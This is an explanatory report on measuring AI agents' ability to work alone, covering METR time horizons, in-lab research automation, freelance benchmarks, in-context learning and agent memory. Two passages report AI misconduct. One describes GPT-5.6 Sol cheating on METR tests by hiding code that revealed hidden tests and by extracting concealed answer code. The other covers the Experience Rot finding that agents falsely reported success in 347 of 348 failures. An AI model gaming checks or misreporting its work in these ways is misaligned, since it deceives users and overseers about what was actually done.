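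### When the tests became too easy

METR estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%, which requires tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger suite and re-estimated 14 models, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released later, was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

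In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, at least three times the January figure for Opus 4.5. METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure longer horizons.

The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR (2026) counts cheating attempts, which exploit bugs in the test or use methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

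| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may hide an ability to solve the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the middle row exceeds five years of full-time work. Cheating also matters for unaided work because, if an agent aims to pass the check, its user can no longer conclude from a pass that the job is done.

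In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The harder set also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did much worse. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

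Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the whole measure is misleading, because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people and its tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. In these tasks, an agent seldom has to deal with other people or manage a scarce resource, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. METR concedes much of the point about realism. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The trend in time horizons is good evidence that agents are getting better at well-defined technical work, but a time horizon of several hours doesn't mean that an agent can do several hours of an ordinary job.

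### Research inside the laboratories

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people also had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

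OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the work on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures with each placed at the geometric midpoint of its time range, crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far less than a working week.

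In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison with data from OpenAI and Google. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, and that METR's chart therefore badly overstates what agents can do in real research. The gap is real, but part of it arises because the two figures measure different things. METR's figure describes particular models on a fixed set of tasks, while OpenAI's depends on what its employees choose to delegate. As agents improve, employees may delegate harder work, which would lower the success rate, or learn which tasks to do themselves, which would raise it. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

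Whether an agent can work alone depends at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. An agent may be ready to monitor an experiment overnight long before it should be allowed to build one. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded in 72% of tasks that involved answering technical questions, 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

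Anthropic published its own index in September, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised even the work that Claude led. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. The index therefore needs outside confirmation, because a model that misses a certain kind of mistake in its work may well miss it again when grading that work.

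Some outside evidence followed in November, when METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, but much of the benefit came from researchers using models as assistants, and people remained in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. So AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it, and a laboratory's pace of progress is weak evidence of how well its agents would work alone.

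### Research questions without a set answer

A more direct test is to give agents a research question and let them work on it alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) did this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the graders knew the questions far better than a busy peer reviewer would.

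The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way. The agents struggled to decide what an experiment should establish and whether its results answered the question, but writing code and running experiments evidently no longer held them back.

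Reproducing a finished study is far easier for AI systems. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can replicate a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, success on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In these tasks, the original researchers have already chosen the question, the method and the result to aim for.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question they have worked on for months. Newer models might also do better. But the weakness has appeared again since, both in METR's judgement tasks and in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index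 of general capability.

### The disputed enzymes

Anthropic announced a more ambitious result in September 2026. Its biology laboratory had used AI agents to find a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists told Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

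According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic then narrowed to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR has a similar pattern, so the find might have practical uses. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this analysis.

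Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but for three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it key findings. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says his main concern is whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or learned of it through training on his data, not who was first. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on any user transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them.

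Mestre is right that the important question is whether his work reached Claude. If Claude found the system without any trace of his work, it did independently what experts had done, which is no less impressive because they did it first. If his findings had reached the model, the agents had far more help than Anthropic believed. Mestre has raised this possibility but has not shown that it happened, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. Anthropic's scientists also haven't published their exact prompts, so nobody else can judge how much direction they count as "high-level".

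By Anthropic's own account, people chose the enzyme family and the database. The agents did the search and, more unusually, found something that no one had described to them in advance. It is not yet clear whether the finding is important, because the researchers have not determined what the viral sequences do and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

### Freelance projects and the Bun port

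Outside research, the best evidence on unaided work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent attempts the whole job, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

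At the launch in late 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. Eight months later, according to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* gives a slightly lower top figure of 15.8%, a difference of less than one project. The newer models also had better harnesses, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so the rise didn't come from the models alone. The top score rose about sixfold in eight months, which is very fast, but the best agent still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six.

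Yet the same model family did most of a much larger job that summer. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to fix its stability problems by moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a full year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts that he instead decided to spend a week finding out whether Claude could do it, and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewrite. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he is not a neutral source on how well its model did.

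He spent about three hours discussing the rewrite with Claude before any coding began, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* He had also chosen the problem and knew the program better than anyone. Claude mainly had to carry out the work under his supervision and find its own errors.

Automatic tests made those errors much easier to find. A port should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so tests written for the Zig version also apply to the Rust version. For example, if a function turns a file path into a web address and the Rust version drops the final slash, a test fails and points to the function. The agent then changes the code and runs the test again, and no person has to check the intermediate versions. Rust's compiler also helps by rejecting code with certain faults. The agent can repeat this cycle thousands of times, and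 the number of tests that still fail shows how much work remains.

An agent that designs a kitchen or animates an advertisement has no such guide. It can check that the file opens and has the right length, but not whether a client would accept the result. On the Remote Labor Index, a human evaluator judges that after the agent has stopped. An early mistake can therefore spoil all the work that builds on it, even in a project much smaller than Bun.

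But tests only catch problems that developers thought to check for. A port can pass every test and still be slow in an unusual case or hard for people to maintain, so someone has to decide whether the tests cover enough before relying on the new version. Bun's developers had been working on the program since 2021, and their tests already specified much of what a correct version must do. A team starting a new product would have to work that out first.

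## Learning within a single session

Many jobs involve details that aren't recorded in any manual or test suite, such as which of two customer lists is up to date. An agent has to learn these while it works, and within a session it can do so only through in-context learning.

### How earlier text affects later output

Before each step, the harness assembles the whole context into one long text. Software splits this text into tokens, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between tokens by a method called attention.

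An attention layer computes three new vectors for every token. The key represents the kind of information the token holds, the value carries the information itself, and the query represents what would be useful at that point in the text. The layer compares the current token's query with its own key and the keys of all the tokens before it. A better match gives a higher score s, and the layer converts the n scores into shares that add up to one:

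aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

It then multiplies each value v by its share and adds up the results, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Suppose an agent reads early in a session that supplier 14 quotes prices in cents, and later has to enter an invoice from that supplier. For simplicity, each earlier line counts as one token. The line about supplier 14 scores 3, a line about supplier 12 scores 1, and a greeting scores 0. Their shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the layer's output comes mostly from the line about supplier 14, and the agent can divide the price by 100.

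A real model repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many sets of queries and keys, so later layers can combine what earlier ones picked out. This lets the model infer a rule from several examples as well as copy a single fact. The model learned how to compute useful queries and keys during training, but the fact about supplier 14 comes entirely from the context.

The software stores the keys and values of the whole history in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with each token. When the operator's software deletes it after the session, the fact about supplier 14 is lost unless the harness saved a record of it.

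### What goes wrong in long contexts

Adding 1,000 irrelevant tokens to the example, each with a score of 0, reduces the share of attention on the line about supplier 14 from 84% to 2%. A well-trained model can counteract this by giving relevant tokens much higher scores. But in a long session, it also has to distinguish the right line from hundreds of similar ones about other suppliers, or about the same supplier before it changed its prices.

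A model's performance may degrade at such lengths because its developer trained it on short contexts and then offered it to customers with long ones. Dario Amodei gave this explanation to Dwarkesh Patel, who quotes it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

The size of a context window is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model can use. Claude Fable 5.1 has a window of a million tokens, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* (KNTS, 2026). Epoch AI has tested how much a longer context helps, using a benchmark where agents play the first five days of a game's campaign ten times. It normally compacts the context at 250,000 tokens, because only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a higher limit. The other models did little better with a longer exact history than with a summary. This may be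 partly because the agents could take notes, which survive compaction. Results from a single game are also not enough to establish how models handle long contexts in general.

Compaction can drop a detail that matters later. "Suppliers use different price formats" accurately summarizes the earlier example, but the agent can't use it to work out what to do with supplier 14's invoice. Still, summarizing old text can work much better than dropping it, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the ARC games.

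### Six kinds of work with something to discover

A model can recall every line of its context and still fail to learn anything useful from it. *Continual Learning Bench*, which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI published in June 2026, tests whether earlier problems make a system better at later ones. (The paper shortens its name to CL-Bench. A separate test called CL-bench examines how well models learn from material supplied along with a question.)

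It has six tasks with 301 problems in all, and each task has its own hidden structure.

| Task | Problems | What a system can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | The layout, codes and units | A migration alters the database after question 20 |
| Fixing bugs in open-source software | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | A second project replaces the first after 9 bugs |
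| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Every channel in use, including those silent at the moment | More channels become active after scans 30 and 60 |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | The factors that affect survival | A new study with its own codes and biases begins every four problems |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times, twice to an earlier one |
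| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The store whose data the system receives, and the irrelevant data mixed in |

Two or three specialists checked whether each task resembled real work, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether there was enough signal to learn from. The designers also wanted the structure to be something a model could not already know from training. They could be surer of this for the invented disease than for the bugs, which come from two public projects that may well have been in the models' training data.

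The database migration is a harsher change than the one in the radio task because it makes some correctly learned facts false. In the radio task, the true set of channels stays the same, and the system only observes more of it.

### From the first query to the migration

The database holds Amazon products and reviews in three groups: office products, electronics and musical instruments. Its ten tables have shortened column names, such as "prc" for price, and deliberate inconsistencies. Electronics prices are in whole cents, for example, while the other two groups use dollars. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question before it answers. A correct answer after q queries earns

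r = 1 − q/15

and a wrong answer earns nothing.

The system starts the first question without even the table names, so it has to list the tables, look at their columns and sample some rows to find out what the codes mean. If this takes six queries and the answer is right, the system earns 0.60.

Answering question 8 requires counting the verified purchases in the electronics data. By then, a system that learns will have found that electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", where a 1 in the column "vrf" marks a verified purchase. It gets the answer, 18,743, with one query and earns 0.93. A system without its history would first have to find the table and work out the code again. If that took two more queries, it would earn 0.80.

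After question 20, the migration changes four things. The table of attributes for musical instruments gets a new name and loses some rows. A query that uses the old name produces an error, so this change is hard to miss. The electronics table gains a second price column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so an old query still runs and returns outdated figures without warning. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear, so an old query silently leaves out part of the data. The office product reviews get a new column for verified purchases, but only 70% of the rows have an entry, so the danger is that the system trusts the column too quickly.

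The scoring penalizes checking everything. If a system relies on what it learned and answers after one query, it scores 14/15 when the old fact still holds and nothing when it doesn't. If two extra queries would reveal the current fact, using them guarantees 12/15. Checking is therefore the better choice when the chance that the old fact is out of date is greater than one in seven. Before the migration, a system that has worked out the layout should mostly rely on what it knows. After the first surprising result, it should start checking again.

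### How the benchmark measures learning

The researchers calculate the gain for each problem t, resetting the system beforehand to get its reward without history:

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

Since a high starting score leaves less to gain, they divide a system's average gain on a task by the most it could have gained. With R for the average reward, the normalised gain is

G = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

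Suppose a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.00. It gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.25. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also scores 0.25, because it gains 0.05 out of a possible 0.20.

One of the paper's best results is on the database task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 points over the 40 questions with its history and 8.20 without it. The history therefore added 13.85 of the 31.80 points still available, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

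Normalised reward uses a similar formula but subtracts the reward GPT-5.4 earned without any history as the same baseline for every system. It shows which system did the job best.

### Keeping everything worked best

The simplest approach, keeping the whole conversation in the context, ranked first. The table compares it with Claude Code, which compacts its context automatically, and with three systems that store selected lessons: Mem0, a notepad that the model itself revises, and ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

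| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Gain on the November leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
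| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. Its figures support this for the notepad and ACE but not clearly for Mem0. With GPT-5.4 as the model for both, Mem0 earned less reward than the full history but had the same gain. On the public leaderboard of *Continual Learning Bench*, whose figures differ somewhat from the paper's, Mem0 has the higher gain. The margins of error are also wide, about nine percentage points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history. They probably understate the uncertainty, because the researchers averaged five runs with history for nearly every system but ran the version without history only once.

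A full history has an advantage in tasks this short because it keeps even the details that looked unimportant at first. A system that uses a notepad or playbook has to choose what to record before it sees the later problems. The paper acknowledges that its sequences are shorter than many real deployments. Over months of work, the full history would no longer fit in the context window, and the system would have to choose what to keep.

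The gains also vary widely between tasks. Applying the formula to the published totals for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gives a normalised gain of 71% in sales forecasting, between 23% and 25% in the database, radio and programming tasks, 7% in the survival task and 3% in poker. Without sales forecasting, the average would drop from 25% to 16%. That task also isolates in-context learning the least, because files the system saves while working on one forecast remain available for the next. A system can therefore build up several years of sales data on disk, even though each new problem supplies only the latest year.

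In the database task, Sonnet 4.6 often earned nothing on a question when it lacked the history. Having the history helped mainly by making these complete failures less common. The model did not become steadily faster, although the example of question 8 might suggest that it did.

Stronger models did not always learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from its full history than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. A model's rank on ordinary benchmarks therefore does not reliably predict how much it will learn during a job.

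All of these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and in late November the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems as the paper. It has no results for Anthropic's Fable models, and Anthropic has not supplied any. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 nor the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has a section on the benchmark, and the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omits it. The closest evidence is from the launch of Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic reported that access to saved files improved the model's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. That ratio cannot be converted into a normalised gain without the underlying scores, and it concerns one game that Anthropic chose. Newer models may learn much better than those in the table, but this benchmark cannot yet show whether they do.

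Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so it is unclear whether a competent person would gain far more than 25%.

### Old mistakes and hasty corrections

*Continual Learning Bench* found that systems often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. For example, a system working with the database might conclude at question 3 that all prices are in dollars, and then repeatedly give wrong answers about electronics prices.

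The way attention works may contribute to this, although the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. In a full history, the mistaken conclusion stays in the context along with every later query that relied on it, so a dozen passages may support the error while only one line of feedback contradicts it. Nothing in the attention formula favours the correction for being newer or better supported, so the model has to have learned to do that in training.

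Systems also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into the latest result. In the sales task, one system received an overall score of 0.945 and decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it changed its forecast to a flat rate of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated the same sales and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. Each score summarised 75 separate forecasts, so the system could not tell from a difference of 0.009 which of them was wrong. It had several years of evidence about New York but gave more weight to a guess about a single number.

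In the survival task, a system with a notepad failed to use what it had already learned. The fifteenth problem asked about 36 groups of patients, but the new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had measured those variables, so the system could have estimated survival from its findings there. But it treated the 28 groups as part of another study and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them. It scored 0.005, almost the same as if it had ignored the differences between patients.

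Sometimes a history made performance worse. Gemini 3 Flash won 197 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when it played each hand without history, but only 95 with its full history. Opus 4.7's winnings fell from 158 to 117. The cards were the same with and without history, which removes much of the luck, but a single run without history is still an unreliable baseline. A plausible explanation is that the models drew false conclusions about their opponents from a few hands, or applied correct ones after the opponent had changed.

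The researchers also measured the gain on the first problem after each change separately from the gain on the problems that followed. With its full history, GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on those first problems, and nearly all its improvement came from further practice under the same conditions. This is closer to handling near-duplicates than to recognising what a new situation has in common with an old one.

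### Could six months on the job fit in the context?

Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become really useful. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a hope among some AI optimists that a model could keep those six months of experience in its context window. If in-context learning worked well enough over that much context, developers would not have to change the model's weights. Supporters can point out that models handle much longer tasks than they used to, and that developers keep finding ways to extend the window.

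As a rough estimate, suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 30,000 words on an average working day. Over 125 working days, that comes to 3.75 million words, or about 5 million tokens, which is five times the context window of Fable 5.1. That gap is large but not absurdly so, though screenshots and video would add far more tokens.

The cost would be high but acceptable for some jobs. An agent calls the model at each step, and the model has to take the whole history into account each time. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading text already in Fable 5.2's cache, so by the end of the six months the history alone would cost $1 per step. An agent that took 500 steps a day would then cost $500 a day, about as much as a well-paid professional. If the cache had expired, processing the history again would cost $40 at the normal price of $8 per million tokens. Anthropic doesn't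 offer a window of this size, and it might charge more for one, because each new token requires more computation as the history grows.

Training a model to use such a history would probably be harder than paying for it. If performance drops when the context is longer than any in training, developers would need training examples that run for months, in which lessons from the first week matter in the last. Patel takes Amodei's remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The Fable models can benefit from more than 250,000 tokens, which suggests that developers are making some progress, but 5 million tokens is twenty times as many.

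Patel also objects that people do not learn by adding to a growing cache. They compress their experience, forgetting most of the details and keeping patterns they can apply elsewhere, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise. A context window does not compress anything by itself. After six months, the evidence that a certain client always pays late would still be spread over forty emails, and the model would have to work out the pattern again each time it was relevant. The model could write the lesson down once and consult the note afterwards, but the system would then depend on good notes as well as a long context.

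His complaint that everything learned in a context is lost unless it gets back into the weights is too strong for a single job. The operator can keep the session open or save the transcript. A newer model could not simply reuse the old model's cache, but it can read the transcript. The complaint is much more convincing for experience across many jobs. If a thousand copies of a model each worked for six months, their combined history would be about 5 billion tokens, and no copy could read what the other 999 had learned. Developers would have to select and condense those lessons to share them, either in notes or by training the weights.

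The results of *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that context length is not the main obstacle within a single job. The best system had the history of a few dozen problems available but achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. A larger window would have given it more evidence about New York's bed frames, but it revised its conclusion because of one score when it already had enough evidence not to.

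## Carrying lessons forward in notes and memory

When a session ends, an agent with fixed weights keeps only what its harness has saved. To learn across sessions, it needs the harness to record an attempt, a model to extract a lesson from the record, and the harness to store that lesson. The harness must then retrieve the lesson for a new task, and the model must apply it. When the lesson is no longer true, the harness or the model must revise it.

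Leading products already include parts of this cycle. OpenAI's documentation, cited in *Continual Learning Exam*, says that "memories" let ChatGPT and Codex carry useful context across chats, such as a user's preferred date format. It says that "skills" give them new capabilities and expertise, which could include instructions for preparing the monthly accounts. Customers can also attach a separate memory system to an agent. *SCLATE* (2026), software for testing agents over days or weeks, runs Claude Code, Codex and Hermes with either their own memory or one of three external systems, including Mem0. Models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory, so a memory feature that helps one model may do little for another.

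### A good repair rule in the wrong place

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) followed the whole cycle in an agent that repairs small programs. The programs belong to nine families, each needing its own kind of repair. A lesson is a text of up to 360 characters that the harness adds to the model's prompt.

In each of 12 rounds, the agent repairs four programs from one family, and the harness records its repairs and the visible tests they fail. The same model then acts as an editor and turns this record into a new lesson. A checking program, the gate, tries the old and new lessons on four more programs. It accepts the new one only if it does clearly better on tests the editor has not seen and not noticeably worse on families from earlier rounds.

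Eight of the runs began with a family of boundary problems, such as a program that should count the readings within a range but wrongly leaves out those exactly at the limits. One accepted lesson ended with "count values where low ≤ x ≤ high". On new boundary programs, lessons like this raised the agent's score by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But the harness added the lesson to every prompt, whatever the program. Scores fell by 0.461 on the "missing" family, by 0.234 on rotation problems and by smaller amounts on two other families. Averaged over all nine families, the boundary gain added 0.044 and the losses subtracted 0.112, so the overall score fell from 0.775 to 0.707. The gate could not have caught this because it only checked earlier families, and there were none in the first round. It then rejected every later proposal, so the lesson stayed in use until the end.

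The agent had recorded, extracted and stored a correct lesson, but the harness retrieved it for the wrong tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the same lessons and repaired programs but counting each lesson only for boundary tasks. The average score over the run was 0.816, compared with 0.713 when every family received the lesson and 0.775 when the agent learned nothing.

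The benefit held up in 27 more runs with the families in random order. On the final test, an agent with one lesson per family scored 0.862, an agent with one shared lesson scored 0.743, and an agent that never updated its memory scored 0.764.

In these runs, however, the harness was given a label for each program's family, which real tasks seldom have. When a classifier chose the family instead, the average score over the run fell from 0.848 to 0.810. Deliberately retrieving a lesson from the wrong family lowered the final score to 0.686, well below the score with no learned lesson. The method also brought no clear gain with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.909 without learning and 0.914 with it. That model had less room to improve, and it often failed at the extraction step. About 43% of its editing responses contained no usable lesson, mostly because they hit the length limit.

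Retrieval can do more harm when two tasks look alike but have opposite goals. *STRATA* (2026) reports one such case in a group of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment. An agent without memory solved the task, but an agent with Hermes's memory retrieved a procedure for the opposite goal, followed it word for word, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Concrete procedures are useful because an agent can carry them out directly, but this also makes them harmful when the agent retrieves the wrong one. Abstract advice does less harm but also helps less. *STRATA* keeps the concrete procedures and links opposite ones, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. With these links, the ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

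### Which lessons to accept

A gate has to let useful lessons in and keep harmful ones out, and it will make some mistakes of both kinds. Suppose a share p of the proposed lessons would help, with an average gain of G, and the rest would hurt, with an average loss of L. If the gate accepts a share a of the helpful lessons and a share b of the harmful ones, then learning improves the agent on average only if

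p·a·G > (1 − p)·b·L

Suppose half the proposals are helpful and half are harmful, and the gate accepts 80% of the helpful ones and 20% of the harmful ones. Memory then helps on average as long as the average loss from an accepted harmful proposal is less than four times the average gain from an accepted helpful one.

Limiting each lesson to its own family of tasks reduces L, because a bad lesson can then harm only a ninth of the tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that a looser gate worked better with this limit. It accepted 287 lessons instead of 63 and raised the final score from 0.862 to 0.953, although 11 of the lessons lowered the next score. When all families shared one lesson, the same gate left the agent worse off than if it had never learned.

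Researchers call the ability to take in new lessons plasticity and the ability to keep old gains stability. The two conflict in a neural network because of catastrophic forgetting. External notes avoid that problem, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that they only move the conflict elsewhere. Saving everything soon fills the store with duplicate and contradictory entries, while saving very little misses useful lessons. The strict gate in the repair experiment erred towards stability. Families with a saved lesson came up again 17 times, and the gate never accepted a better lesson for any of them.

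*Continual Learning Bench* found a similar division between systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was best at carrying knowledge into changed conditions but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the full conversation history, which beat the dedicated memory systems overall, adapted fastest.

How useful a memory system looks also depends on whether the tasks give it anything to reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this problem, using tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning. In its "compositional" streams, a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working. For instance, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it inside a larger program. In its "naive" streams, the tasks aren't guaranteed to have anything in common.

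*Agent Plasticity* (2026) summarises the test as measuring plasticity, the stability of reused experience, and generalisation. The compositional streams distinguished memory designs much more clearly than the naive streams, which could hardly separate them. A memory system that shows no benefit on an ordinary series of tasks may therefore have had nothing to carry over. *AgentCL* also includes MemProbe, a method for finding out which design choices matter. It stores interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences during consolidation.

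Filtering lessons matters more as they accumulate, because a new lesson can undo the benefit of an old one. Wang (2026) found in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the optimization procedure also checked whether performance on earlier tasks had dropped.

### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson that was correct when an agent saved it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a meeting and puts the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent uses "attendees" again, and the service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field. The agent tells the user the meeting is scheduled, but the calendar entry has no participants.

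The researchers ran many such tests with six models and compared agents that had done one earlier task with agents that had done none. Some changes altered the meaning of a number without changing its range, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. When the documentation did not explain what the number meant, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time.

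Better documentation helped agents without experience much more than agents with outdated experience. With complete documentation, the inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, and the experienced agents in 26% to 49%. The 49% comes from tests where the tool definition in the agent's context already listed the new field. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. When they failed despite complete documentation, they reported success in 347 of 348 cases.

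Xu and colleagues found the same failure whether the earlier task was still in the conversation, as in the main tests, or the agent relied on memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills. Telling the agent about the update barely helped. Having it check the stored result after each change worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The set-up was harsh because the services accepted outdated requests without an error message. None of the six models tested was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

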